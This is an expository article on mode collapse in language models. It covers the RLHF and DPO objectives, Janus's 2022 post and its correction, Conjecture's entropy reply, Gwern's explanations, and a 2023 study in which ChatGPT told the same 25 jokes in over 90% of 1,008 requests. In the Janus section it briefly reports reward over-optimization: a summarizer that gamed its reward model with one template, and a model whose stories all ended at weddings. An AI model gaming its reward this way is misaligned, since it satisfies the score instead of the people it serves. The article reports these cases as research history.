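# The 2023 ChatGPT joke study and the loss of variety in language model output

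## How chatbots are trained, and the first reports of mode collapse (2022 to March 2023)

Mode collapse in a language model is the concentration of output on a few answers when many would be acceptable. In a commonly cited study published in June 2023, Sophie Jentzsch of the German Aerospace Center and Kristian Kersting of TU Darmstadt repeatedly asked ChatGPT for jokes and found that the same 25 made up over 90% of the 1,008 it produced. People who cite the result often blame reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method that OpenAI used to turn a text predictor into an assistant. Jentzsch and Kersting did not test that explanation, which researchers had been debating since November 2022.

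### From text predictor to assistant

A base model is a language model trained only to predict text. Given a prompt $x$, it assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next, and the probability of a whole continuation $y$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_t \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

To produce text, a program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the prompt and repeats. This process, called sampling, is why one prompt can lead to many different texts. A setting called temperature changes the probabilities before each draw. At temperature $T$, the program raises every probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results so that they add up to one. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. Near 0, the program almost always picks the most likely token. A temperature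 above 1 makes unlikely tokens more likely, though sometimes only slightly. If two tokens have probabilities of 99% and 1%, for example, a temperature of 1.4 changes them to about 96% and 4%.

Base models are awkward to use because they continue text, such as a web page, rather than do what a user asks. Post-training, meaning all training after the base model, is supposed to fix this. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI did it for InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. The company hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote example answers. GPT-3 learned to imitate these on about 13,000 prompts, a step known as supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The contractors then ranked alternative answers to 33,000 prompts, and OpenAI used the rankings to train a reward model, a network that gives any answer a single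 score for how much the raters would like it. In the last step, the language model answered another 31,000 prompts, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO adjusted it so that its answers scored higher. The contractors preferred the answers of a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the untuned GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

The last step has a compact mathematical form, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write as

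$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi(y \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

The first term is the average reward of the answers the model itself produces. The second is the KL penalty, which averages $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over those same answers. It is zero when the model matches a fixed reference model (normally the SFT model) and grows as the tuned model favors answers that the reference model would rarely give. The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Rafailov and colleagues justify the penalty on the grounds that the reward model is reliable only on text like the text it was fitted to, and that without the penalty the tuned model could collapse onto single high-reward answers. So people who worked on these methods knew that collapse was a risk, and the standard recipe already included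 a safeguard against it.

How good is the guard? The best possible solution to the objective is known exactly:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

where $Z(x)$ only makes the probabilities add up to one. If two answers earn the same reward, they keep whatever odds they had in the reference model, and no variety goes missing between them. If one earns $d$ points more, its odds against the other rise by a factor of $e^{d/\beta}$. With $\beta$ at 0.1, a lead of one point multiplies the odds by about 22,000. RLHF therefore need not destroy variety, but a small and steady lean in the ratings can be enough to do it, and the reward for an answer does not drop because the model has given the same answer a thousand times before.

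Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method Rafailov and colleagues introduced in May 2023, gets to the same place without a separate reward model. They solve the formula above for the reward and put the result into a standard model of how raters choose between two answers. The inconvenient $Z(x)$ cancels, and what remains is a loss that trains directly on pairs of a better answer $y_w$ and a worse one $y_l$:

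$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The ideal solution is the same as for RLHF, so the arithmetic about small leads also applies here. Developers have since moved on from the single pipeline of 2022. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) describes how open recipes added DPO in 2024, large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning became central in 2025, and recipes split into many specialist models in 2026.

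### Janus's post and its correction

The name "mode collapse" comes from generative adversarial networks, image generators that sometimes get stuck producing only a handful of different pictures. It differs from "model collapse", which is the degradation of models trained on the output of other models. Specialists also confuse the two terms. One paper is titled *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* on the ICLR conference site and *Attributing Model Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* on the site of the research group EleutherAI.

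Janus, a pseudonymous researcher at the AI safety company Conjecture, popularized the term for language models on 8 November 2022 with a post called *Mysteries of mode collapse*. The post compared davinci, the original GPT-3 base model, with text-davinci-002, a version OpenAI had tuned to follow instructions. The tuned model gave nearly the same reply to "are bugs real?" each time at temperature 1, saying that there is no one answer, and it often put more than 99% of the probability on a single next token. When the prompt requested a random integer between 0 and 100, davinci spread the probability fairly evenly, with slightly more on 42, while the tuned model strongly favored 97. With other wordings of the request, the tuned model's most likely number was usually 97, 33 or 42, and its probability ranged from about 10% to 70%.

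Janus at first thought the bugs answer was a stock reply that the model had learned for controversial questions. A story in the clipped style of the forum 4chan, told by a lawyer working for Google's chatbot LaMDA, changed Janus's mind. In sample after sample, the lawyer walked out just as the story was getting started. OpenAI's training examples are unlikely to have included many stories of that kind, so the loss of variety seemed to have spread well beyond them.

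Janus also tried to get more varied replies by raising the temperature. A setting of 1.4 made little difference. At 1.9 the text soon turned into nonsense, but up to the first nonsense word it still followed the same reply. This is expected, because a moderate increase in temperature barely lowers the chance of picking a token that has 99% of the probability, and an increase large enough to displace that token also makes thousands of absurd tokens more likely. Janus then rewrote parts of the bugs answer by hand and had the model continue from there. The model often kept to the change for about a sentence, then returned to the old ending. Janus called such endings attractors, and had found none like them in the base model, even at low temperature.

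Not every prompt had this effect. When Janus presented the request for a random number as a session with a Python interpreter, text-davinci-002 gave a fairly flat distribution, flatter than davinci's.

The post's original title was "Mysteries of mode collapse due to RLHF". On 19 November Janus published a correction, *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, after several credible sources said that OpenAI had not trained text-davinci-002 with RLHF. Janus had believed for months that it had, and had discussed this with dozens of people, none of whom objected. A commenter pointed to OpenAI's newly released index of models, which listed the method as "FeedME", supervised fine-tuning on human-written answers and on model outputs that raters had scored 7 out of 7. *How Much Better is OpenAI's Newest GPT-3 Model?*, from the data-labeling company Scale, also describes text-davinci-003 as the true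 RLHF model and text-davinci-002 as trained without RLHF.

This removed the main evidence that RLHF caused mode collapse, but not all of it. Jan Leike, a leader of OpenAI's alignment team, had told another commenter that the top-rated outputs came from a mix of earlier models, with probably very few from base models. If some of those earlier models had gone through RLHF, text-davinci-002 could have picked up their narrowness by imitating them, but no one outside OpenAI could check. Janus also had two examples of actual RLHF, both accidental or extreme. OpenAI had once optimized a summarizer so heavily against its reward model that it wrote every summary to one template, typos included. And Paul Christiano, a pioneer of the method, had told Janus about a model that OpenAI overtrained to produce positive sentiment, after which every story it continued ended up at a wedding party. These examples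 show that RLHF can cause collapse when the optimization goes too far, but they are little evidence about an ordinary commercial model.

People still associated RLHF with mode collapse after the correction. *Compendium of problems with RLHF*, a list of RLHF's flaws on the Effective Altruism Forum, includes mode collapse and describes it as "expected when doing RL".

### Conjecture's reply and the argument over entropy

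On 20 March 2023, six days after the release of GPT-4, researchers at Conjecture published *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, a reply to the earlier post from their own company. The reply used models that OpenAI now offered from three stages of training: code-davinci-002 (the base model), text-davinci-002 (SFT) and text-davinci-003 (RLHF). The first draft used davinci as the base model until commenters pointed out that the two tuned models were not built from it.

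The Conjecture researchers measured entropy, $H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$, which describes how spread out a set of probabilities is. A model choosing evenly among the integers from 0 to 100 has an entropy of about 6.7 bits, and one that always picks 97 has an entropy of zero. On Janus's first prompt, the SFT model collapsed to 97 and the RLHF model did not. Over four prompts, two from Janus and two new, the researchers did not find consistently higher entropy in the base model. They also sampled ten continuations of the lawyer story from davinci, and the narrator left in six. The base model therefore showed the same tendency, although they sampled at a temperature of 0.3, which narrows any model's output.

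The comparison used only four prompts, and the two new ones, a Python session and a command-line session, closely resembled the format in which Janus had already found no collapse. The researchers also recast them as questions and answers and still found no collapse. A more serious weakness, which commenters on Janus's correction had already pointed out, is that OpenAI did not disclose what data went into each model, so a difference between two models could come from the data as easily as from the training method. To tell which was responsible, someone would have to train several models on known data, changing only the method.

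In their reply, the researchers also suggested why RLHF might reduce variety less than ordinary fine-tuning. RLHF includes a KL penalty, which ordinary fine-tuning usually lacks, and two models with a small KL divergence between them must also have similar entropy. This bound is correct, but the penalty does not force the divergence to be small. If the reference model gives some answer one time in a hundred and the tuned model gives it every time, the divergence is $\log 100$, about 4.6. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the penalty for this total collapse is less than half a point of reward. The researchers also warned that the constants in their bound might be too large for it to matter in practice.

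They added a note after OpenAI released its technical report on GPT-4. A calibrated model's stated probabilities match how often it is right. The report showed that GPT-4 lost calibration in post-training and became more confident in its answers on test questions. The researchers accepted this as a case of RLHF lowering entropy. They still maintained that the effect was less clear-cut than many readers of the forum believed, and said they knew of no strong argument for why RLHF should cause more collapse than other fine-tuning.

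In the comments, the essayist Gwern Branwen was not persuaded. Gwern had spent an evening trying to write Japanese waka verse with text-davinci-003 and got no usable poem, while text-davinci-002 easily changed topics and even forms. Gwern's impression was that variety fell at each step from davinci to text-davinci-002 to text-davinci-003. Gwern had no counts to support this, but also raised a serious objection to the measurement, which was that next-token entropy can stay high while whole texts converge. A grandmaster facing a mediocre chess player has many good moves at each turn, and all of them lead to the same result. Similarly, Christiano's wedding stories could have varied a lot from word to word and still all ended in a wedding.

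Simple arithmetic supports the objection. If a story has 200 places where either of two synonyms would fit, a model that chooses evenly between them has one bit of entropy at each place and can write $2^{200}$ versions, but a reader will still say they are all the same story. Conjecture's number prompts could not reveal this problem, because the answer was the next token and no text followed it that could converge.

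Gwern suggested comparing whole texts through embeddings, lists of numbers that place texts of similar meaning close together. The reply's author had already tried this with OpenAI's embedding model and given up, because it put similar completions far apart. The author also doubted that RLHF needs special measures against collapse, and mentioned a remark in an Anthropic paper that the KL penalty may be irrelevant. If correct, that remark would also weaken the reply's own argument, which relied on the penalty to preserve entropy. Gwern answered that OpenAI had mixed training on the original text back in, which works much like a penalty. Ouyang and colleagues did this, though their stated purpose was to repair losses on standard language benchmarks. Gwern cared most about how often whole texts come out the same, but the only count of this in the exchange covered just the ten lawyer stories.

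## The joke study: 1,008 jokes and what was counted (January to July 2023)

Jentzsch and Kersting (2023), two researchers in Germany, asked ChatGPT for a joke a thousand times between 22 and 31 January 2023, about two months before the argument under Conjecture's post. They had already collected a much larger sample by the time Gwern asked how often whole texts come out the same. Their paper, *ChatGPT is fun, but it is not funny!*, is about humor and does not use the words "mode collapse". They first released it in June and published it in July in the proceedings of a Toronto workshop on the computational analysis of subjectivity, sentiment and social media.

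The study began after the researchers noticed, in ordinary use, that ChatGPT often told exactly the same jokes, and that the jokes were surprisingly polished for a system that still made mistakes elsewhere. They suspected that it was repeating jokes from its training data, or even that OpenAI had given it a fixed list. OpenAI did not share how the system worked, so they could only investigate by asking it for jokes repeatedly.

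### A thousand requests

ChatGPT was then a website running a model that OpenAI said it had fine-tuned from the GPT-3.5 series and trained with a reward model, as part of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Programs had no official way to query it, so Jentzsch and Kersting entered their prompts through an unofficial wrapper, at no more than 74 an hour, and the site was often down. They rotated through ten wordings of the request, such as "Can you tell me a joke, please?" and "I would love to hear a joke."

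The researchers made each request in a new conversation, so the model had no access to its earlier jokes and could not use them to avoid or copy what it had already written. They could not see the model's probabilities or choose the temperature, so their result describes ChatGPT as OpenAI served it, at settings unknown to outsiders.

Jentzsch and Kersting may also have sampled two different models. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* list an upgrade to the model on 30 January, the day before the joke collection ended. Jentzsch and Kersting warn that ChatGPT keeps changing and give their dates for that reason, but they do not discuss this upgrade. It is unlikely to have exaggerated the repetition, because if two versions of a model favor different jokes, pooling their output makes the sample look more varied than the versions are on average. The same is true of pooling the jokes from ten wordings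 of the request.

### From 1,008 jokes to 25

Almost every response contained exactly one joke, but the prompt "do you know any good jokes?" sometimes produced several, so a thousand requests led to 1,008 jokes. The researchers saw no other effect of the wording, though they do not break the counts down by prompt.

They then reduced the list in three steps. Removing exact duplicates left 348 texts, so nearly two thirds of the responses were exact copies of another. Removing opening phrases ("How about this one") and differences in formatting left 128. Finally, they grouped jokes that made the same pun. For example, jokes about why the bicycle fell over and why it could not stand up by itself counted as one, because in both the bicycle was "two-tired".

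This produced a list of the 25 most frequent jokes. The researchers do not explain why they stopped at 25, but the last two on the list appeared five times each, and none of the unlisted jokes they quote appeared more than three times. These were the top eight:

| Joke | Punchline | Count | Share of 1,008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarecrow wins an award | outstanding in his field | 140 | 13.9% |
| Tomato turns red | saw the salad dressing | 122 | 12.1% |
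| Math book is sad | too many problems | 121 | 12.0% |
| Scientists don't trust atoms | they make up everything | 119 | 11.8% |
| Cookie goes to the doctor | feeling crumbly | 79 | 7.8% |
| Bicycle can't stand up | two-tired | 52 | 5.2% |
| Frog calls the insurance company | a jump in his car | 36 | 3.6% |
| Chicken crosses the playground | to get to the other slide | 33 | 3.3% |

The other 17 appeared between 5 and 23 times each. Two of the favorites were still appearing in January 2024. *The Last Laugh*, an online essay about humor as a test for language models, includes answers from that month to a request for the single funniest joke. GPT-3.5 gave the scarecrow joke, and GPT-4 gave the atoms joke.

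The totals in the paper differ slightly. Jentzsch and Kersting write that the top 25 cover 917 of the jokes, and a few paragraphs later that 909 jokes were identical to one of the 25. The counts in their appendix add up to 920. As shares of 1,008 these are 91.0%, 90.2% and 91.3%, so "over 90%" is correct for all three. The 909 "identical" jokes cannot all have matched word for word, because only 92 of the 121 math book jokes had the standard wording. That leaves at most 891 exact matches, even if every other joke on the list never varied.

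They also write that the top four jokes make up more than half of the sample. The four counts add up to 502, which is more than half of the top 25's total but only 49.8% of the sample. These are small slips, and other researchers can recount using the study's code and its file of every joke, both released in a repository called *JokeGPT WASSA23* (2023).

The 90% figure leaves out something important, which is how unevenly ChatGPT used the 25 jokes. A model that told each of them equally often would get the same headline as one that told the scarecrow joke 880 times and each of the others once or twice. A better summary is the chance that two separate requests lead to the same joke. If joke $i$ appeared $n_i$ times, its share is $n_i/1008$, and the chance that two requests both draw it is the square of that share. Adding up the squares for the whole list gives

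$$\sum_{i=1}^{25}\left(\frac{n_i}{1008}\right)^2 = \frac{140^2 + 122^2 + \cdots + 5^2}{1008^2} = \frac{78{,}068}{1{,}016{,}064} \approx 0.077$$

or about one in 13. The 88 jokes outside the list would add almost nothing, because each of them is rare. Ecologists do the same calculation for species, and read the inverse as an effective number. In that sense ChatGPT had about 13 jokes, since a model choosing evenly among 13 would repeat itself just as often. About 81% of the total comes from the top four alone. Someone who asked five times would have ten pairs of answers to compare, and could expect 0.77 matching pairs on average, so it is no surprise that the researchers noticed the problem before they measured it.

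These numbers depend on judgments about what counts as the same joke. The researchers counted the chicken crossing the road and the chicken crossing the playground as separate jokes, as they did two jokes about a computer at the doctor's (one has a virus, the other a byte). Merging each pair would make ChatGPT look a little more repetitive. Counting by exact wording would make it look less repetitive, but few people would consider a joke new because the bicycle fell over instead of failing to stand up.

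### The other tenth

About half of the 99 jokes outside Jentzsch and Kersting's top 25 were altered versions of jokes on that list. In one, a duck crossed the playground to get to the other slide. In another, a physics book was sad because it had so many problems, which still works but less well. A third lost the pun because the physics book was instead sad that it had many formulas to memorize and few friends to share them with.

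ChatGPT sometimes joined the halves of two jokes. In one real joke, a man puts his watch in the blender because he wants to make time fly. ChatGPT twice gave the same reason for a man putting his money in the blender, which makes no sense. The researchers describe this as a cross between the watch joke and one about a man who puts his money in the freezer because he wants cold hard cash. But number 23 on the list in their appendix, about a man who puts his money in the blender to make liquid assets, is a closer match. ChatGPT probably joined that joke's setup to the punchline of the watch joke.

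The jokes varied even less in form than in content. All but one of the 1,008 consisted of a question and an answer, and nearly all relied on a pun. The tenth of the sample outside the 90% figure therefore added few different kinds of joke, and the sample was narrower in this respect than that figure suggests.

This changed somewhat when the researchers asked for jokes on a specific topic, in a few extra trials outside the main sample. A request about physics students produced a joke about one who broke up with a lab partner because there was no chemistry, probably adapted from an existing joke about two teachers. When they repeated a request about machine learning, the answers differed. In one, an algorithm crossed the road to reach the other side of the training data set. In another, an algorithm was pessimistic because of its negative bias, and in a third, a neural network went to therapy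 because it suffered from overfitting. The researchers thought these did not quite work as jokes. They did not count how often such answers recurred, but the examples fit Janus's finding that, with random numbers, the amount of collapse depended heavily on the prompt.

### Explaining and recognizing jokes

In February Jentzsch and Kersting asked ChatGPT to explain why each of the 25 jokes was funny, and judged 23 of the explanations accurate. Some of the jokes it explained correctly depend on words that sound alike, such as "two-tired" and "too tired", which are harder for a model that processes text in chunks, without sound. ChatGPT also correctly described the joke about the chicken crossing the road as an anti-joke, which is funny because it lacks a punchline.

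ChatGPT explained two jokes incorrectly. The joke about the chicken in the playground works because "other slide" sounds like "other side", but ChatGPT explained it as a pun on playground slides and slides in baseball. For the joke about the man with his money in the freezer, ChatGPT invented a figurative meaning of "cold hard cash" in which "cold" means safe from theft.

The figure of 23 may be slightly too high. ChatGPT said the tomato blushed because the salad was dressed up and looked nice, but the usual reading is that the tomato caught the salad getting dressed. The researchers accepted ChatGPT's explanation and report no independent raters.

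*Comparing Apples to Oranges* (2025), a study of how well models explain 600 jokes of four types, offers some evidence on whether ChatGPT had memorized the explanations along with the jokes. According to the paper, the models had probably seen most of the jokes before, but a search for explanations of some of them rarely found any. If that also holds for the 25, ChatGPT produced most of the good explanations without simply recalling them. The chicken crossing the road is probably an exception, because people have explained that joke many times.

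ChatGPT also explained jokes that had no point. One of the rare failures among the 1,008 was about a cookie that goes to the gym "to get a-cookie-dized". When Jentzsch and Kersting asked, "Can you explain why this joke is funny", ChatGPT replied that it was a pun on "categorized". They concluded that ChatGPT would offer an explanation even when it could find no joke, but their prompt already assumed that there was one.

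Their last experiment, from 23 February to 1 March, avoided this by asking "What kind of sentence is that" and checking whether ChatGPT brought up humor. OpenAI had changed the service again on 13 February. The researchers rewrote the 25 jokes by hand to remove the pun, the odd topic (such as a scarecrow winning an award) or the question-and-answer format. In the version without the pun, the scarecrow won an award because he did very good work. When they also removed the odd topic, a scientist won for the same reason. When they removed only the format, the sentence stated that the scarecrow won an award because he was outstanding in his field.

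| Version of the joke | Sentences | Called a joke | Humor mentioned in passing | Humor not mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 25 | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| No pun | 19 | 8 | 1 | 10 |
| No pun, ordinary topic | 25 | 0 | 0 | 25 |
| No question format | 25 | 9 | 4 | 12 |
| No question format, no pun | 25 | 0 | 0 | 25 |

(The "no pun" group has only 19 sentences because the researchers left out jokes whose topic was ordinary to begin with.)

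Jentzsch and Kersting took this as evidence that one typical feature of a joke is not enough to mislead ChatGPT, and that this shows some understanding of humor. The results for the question format support the first part, since ChatGPT never called an ordinary question and answer a joke. However, the experiment did not test an odd topic on its own. The researchers' summary lists the sentences in the last row as keeping the odd topic, but those sentences are about scientists, drivers and schoolboys, and contain none of the three features.

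ChatGPT also did worse than this reading suggests. It called 8 of 19 sentences jokes after the pun was removed, including one that said scientists don't trust atoms because they tend to lie. It did not mention humor for 12 of the 25 sentences that kept the pun but not the question format. The prompt may explain part of this, because "What kind of sentence is that" sounds like a grammar question, and "a declarative sentence" is a good answer to it.

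In *Pun Unintended*, Zangari and Marcuzzo (2025) tested newer models on a larger set of altered puns and found the same weakness. They replaced the key word in each of 200 puns in four ways. For instance, "long fairy tales have a tendency to dragon" (drag on) was changed to end in "wyvern", "prolong", "brag gone" or "tick". They asked seven models whether each sentence contained a pun. GPT-4o did best overall, but it correctly rejected only 33% of the altered puns when the replacement sounded like the original word. Its best result was 59%, for replacements that kept the hidden meaning, like "prolong". The models were not answering yes to everything, because each was right about 80% of the time or more on random sentences with no pun.

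Five native English speakers then examined 80 of GPT-4o's wrong answers. In 66, it had given a meaning that the sentence did not support, and in 50 it had paired words that were not similar enough to make a pun. Zangari and Marcuzzo suspect that tokenization contributes to these errors because it hides how words sound, and that training on human preferences makes models too likely to agree that a sentence contains a pun. They did not test either explanation.

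### Where the jokes came from

Jentzsch and Kersting rejected their idea of a hard-coded list, mainly because the counts were so uneven. If ChatGPT had picked at random from a list of 25 jokes, each would have appeared about 37 times, give or take about 6. The scarecrow joke appeared 140 times and the alligator joke 5 times, both far outside that range. These counts rule out a list in which every joke was equally likely to be picked, but not one with unequal odds. The altered and spliced jokes are better evidence, since nobody would include a joke about a man who blends his money to make time fly in a list of approved jokes. Even so, *CleanComedy* (2024) cites the study as finding that the jokes "appear to be hard-coded", the opposite of what Jentzsch and Kersting concluded.

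The researchers thought it more likely that the model had memorized the jokes. All 25 already existed, and an ordinary web search found them in the same wording. A later study of pun writing, *A good pun is its own reword* (2024), makes this more plausible. It gave models the words for a pun and measured how many of the other words in each model's pun also appeared in a human pun built on the same words. It counted an overlap of half or more as copying, and found that larger models copied more. It suggests that larger models memorize more of their training text, and that this makes it harder for them to write new puns.

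Memorization explains how ChatGPT could produce the scarecrow joke, but not why it produced that joke 140 times, since the model had presumably memorized many of the thousands of other jokes on the web. Jentzsch and Kersting hypothesized that the most frequent jokes were learned and memorized in training, "e.g., in the RLHF step", and said they would test this if they ever got access to the details of the training.

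The counts cannot show whether ChatGPT's preference for certain jokes came from RLHF or from earlier training. ChatGPT told the scarecrow joke 28 times as often as the alligator joke. Suppose the model was equally likely to tell either before RLHF. By the formula for the ideal result of RLHF, with $\beta$ at 0.1, a reward only a third of a point higher for the scarecrow joke would produce that ratio, because $0.1 \times \ln 28 \approx 0.33$. But the ratio would be the same if the raters liked both jokes equally and the earlier model already preferred the scarecrow joke by 28 to 1, perhaps because it is common on the web or because someone wrote it into the example answers for supervised fine-tuning. To tell these cases apart, someone would have to give the model the same requests before and after each stage of training, but the study tested only the finished model, not the base model or the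 SFT model.

The study also had no human comparison. Jentzsch and Kersting point out that people rarely invent jokes on the spot either, and mostly retell ones they have heard. This is a fair defense of ChatGPT's originality, but a weaker defense of its variety. One person may know a dozen jokes, but a thousand people would know many different ones between them, and ChatGPT was by then answering a very large number of people. The study didn't collect jokes from a thousand people, so how far ChatGPT's variety fell short of theirs is unknown.

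The researchers acknowledged most of these limits. They noted that humor is subjective, that they looked only at short standalone jokes, and that they could not trace any output to the training data or the RLHF examples. They planned to repeat the tasks on GPT-4 and on two models with public weights, LLaMA and GPT-NeoX. The last two are base models, so the researchers would have tested text predictors that had never gone through RLHF, although neither was the model OpenAI had used to build ChatGPT.

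## How a humor study became evidence of mode collapse (2023 to 2024)

Early readers of the joke study mostly took it as a finding about humor. Popular Science's *ChatGPT is, scientifically speaking, not funny* predicted that the chatbot would flop at an open mic night. Business Insider listed comedy as a field ChatGPT had yet to threaten, but wrongly reported that all 1,008 jokes came from the single prompt "do you know any good jokes?" *A Confederacy of Models* (Gómez-Rodríguez and Williams, 2023) cited the study only for the claim that humor is hard for machines. Its raters gave an average humor score of 3.3 out of 10 to comic stories by the GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT, 6.5 to Claude's and 6.4 to those by human writers.

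Gwern read the study differently. Gwern had already described mode collapse in ChatGPT's poetry in a comment under Janus's post, and added the study as a second example. The paper also appears in Gwern's "AI mode collapse" directory, a long list of links. The list includes research on calibration and reward models, but also a 2001 Dilbert strip about a random number generator, so inclusion shows only that Gwern considered an item relevant.

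### Gwern's explanation

Gwern first developed the explanation to account for ChatGPT's rhyming. At its release, ChatGPT could write long stretches of flawless rhyming verse, which earlier GPT-3 models had barely managed. After reading more of the poems, Gwern noticed that they were nearly all alike, with four-line stanzas, very regular lines and often an upbeat ending. ChatGPT kept rhyming even when users told it not to. Sawicki and colleagues saw something similar in 2023 when they asked GPT models for poems in the style of Walt Whitman, who is famous for not rhyming. Even with 17 example poems in the prompt, only about a quarter of the results avoided the rhymed, regular form.

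Gwern attributed this to tokenization and to the raters. A model reads text as tokens, and the tokens for "two-tired" and "too tired" don't show that the phrases sound alike, so the model can learn this only indirectly, from what people write. Gwern thinks GPT models mostly fail to learn it. A model that hasn't learned it can't distinguish a pun from a question followed by an unrelated answer.

The reward model can't correct this, because it is another GPT model that reads the same tokens. It can learn that raters liked a particular joke, but not how to recognize a new pun on sound. During RLHF, a new pun is therefore risky, while a joke the raters have already approved is safe, so the model settles on a few memorized ones. Gwern gave the same reason for ChatGPT's made-up explanations of jokes. If the model can't tell a good pun from a meaningless one, its safest policy is to treat anything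 in the form of a joke as one, as it did with the cookie that went to the gym "to get a-cookie-dized".

The last part of the argument is that RLHF scores each conversation separately. If one knock-knock joke scores even slightly higher than the rest, the model isn't penalized for telling it to every user who asks. It could learn not to repeat a joke within a conversation, but its score doesn't depend on what it told other users. Another commenter under Janus's post similarly argued that the reward function takes one prompt and one answer as input, so it can't represent how human preferences depend on how often the model gives an answer.

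Gwern later complained, in a comment on a post that tested chatbots with jokes about sloths, that researchers keep testing tuned chatbots and presenting the results as the limits of language models. According to Gwern, the GPT-3 base model was quite funny and good at satire, though not at puns. Gwern said a fair test would include base models with decent prompts and pick the best of several samples. This criticism applies to the joke study, which tested only ChatGPT but is subtitled "Humor is still challenging Large Language Models". Because the study had no base model for comparison, Gwern also cannot use it to show that RLHF did any damage.

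### How well the explanation holds up

Gwern is right that standard RLHF rates each answer in isolation. This shows that RLHF doesn't penalize repetition, but not that RLHF caused it. The missing penalty still matters because a base model's training does discourage repetition, by penalizing the model whenever it gives a low probability to a joke that someone actually wrote. In RLHF, only the KL penalty keeps the model close to the base model's range of jokes.

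There is also reason to think that reward training actively concentrates output. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) points out that a model trained on reward alone does best by giving only the highest-scoring answer. A weak KL penalty still allows collapse. But if several jokes tie for the highest score, the average reward is the same no matter how the model divides its answers among them.

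*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that collapse also happens among equally good answers, as a result of how the training proceeds. A simple case shows how this can work. Suppose a model tells joke $i$ with probability $p_i$, which it computes from an internal score $z_i$ in the usual way, $p_i = e^{z_i}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$. Each training step moves the score in proportion to

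$$\frac{\partial}{\partial z_i}\sum_j p_j r_j = p_i\,(r_i - \bar r)$$

where $r_i$ is the joke's reward and $\bar r$ is the model's current average. If two jokes earn the same above-average reward but the model tells one of them ten times as often, that joke's score rises ten times as fast, and its lead grows. The paper's remedy is to scale rewards by the inverse of the probability, which cancels the factor $p_i$. So reinforcement learning can produce repetition as well as tolerate it, but in this case it only enlarges a lead that the joke already had.

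The lead could easily come from the web, where all 25 jokes are common. Gwern later partly accepted this, commenting that the GPT-3 base model also fell back on memorized jokes when forced to make a pun, and that RLHF made the habit worse. The base model's preference need not have been extreme if, as one commenter under Janus's post suggested, tuning acts mainly like a lower temperature. Halving the temperature squares the odds between any two answers, so a base model that told the scarecrow joke about 5.3 times as often as the alligator joke would end up at ChatGPT's ratio of 28 to 1.

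The claim about tokenization is harder to defend. ChatGPT gave Jentzsch and Kersting accurate explanations of 23 of the 25 jokes, including the "two-tired" bicycle, which a model that has no information about sound should have failed to explain. Perhaps it had memorized the explanation. Gwern tried to rule out memorization by asking ChatGPT about an original pun, and got six different explanations, all wrong, but he tested only one pun. ChatGPT may also have learned the link between "two-tired" and "too tired" from text and still been unable to work out unfamiliar pairs. That would fit the trouble newer models have with altered puns, but not ChatGPT's failure to explain "other slide", which is also an old joke.

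A bigger problem for the tokenization explanation is that most of ChatGPT's favorites do not depend on sound. "Make up" (in the joke about atoms), "problems" and "dressing" each have two meanings, and "outstanding" differs from "out standing" only by a space. These four jokes account for half the sample, and tokenization removes little of the information needed to understand them. Gwern could answer that ChatGPT settled on these puns because it could follow them, but that does not explain why it relied so heavily on four when the web has a great many puns on double meanings.

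Gwern's argument about raters rests on their taste as well as on tokenization. Few raters are poetry experts, and rhyming verse is easier to judge than free verse, so they would tend to reward rhyme. Gwern noted that Claude, which Anthropic trained with feedback from an AI system following written principles, wrote much more varied poetry. Since Claude also went through reinforcement learning, the comparison points to the raters' taste as the cause. However, the two companies' models differed in many other ways, and Gwern's evidence was mostly personal experience.

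### Why mode collapse persists

In a note titled *Generative AI mode collapse*, Gwern explains why developers have done little about the problem. Tuning often makes the default answer much better, and a casual user sees only a few answers, while the loss of variety shows only across many. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) describes the same problem in the measurements that developers use during training. Each answer from a collapsed model can score well, so scoring answers one at a time will not detect the collapse. Each of ChatGPT's 140 scarecrow jokes, for example, was a good reply on its own.

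Gwern also notes that text from ChatGPT has spread across the internet, and that companies use it to train competing models, which then pick up its narrowness without any RLHF of their own. This makes the joke result harder to test on recent base models. If one favors the scarecrow joke, it may be because its training data contains so many copies of the joke from ChatGPT. A clean test needs a base model whose training data ends before ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

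### The first controlled measurements

*Detecting Mode Collapse in Language Models via Narration* (2024) examined 4,374 stories from three OpenAI models and found that collapse increased with successive versions of GPT-3. This agrees with Gwern's impression from writing Japanese verse, but, like Conjecture's comparison, it depends on models whose training data OpenAI did not disclose. Researchers had to train models themselves to avoid that problem.

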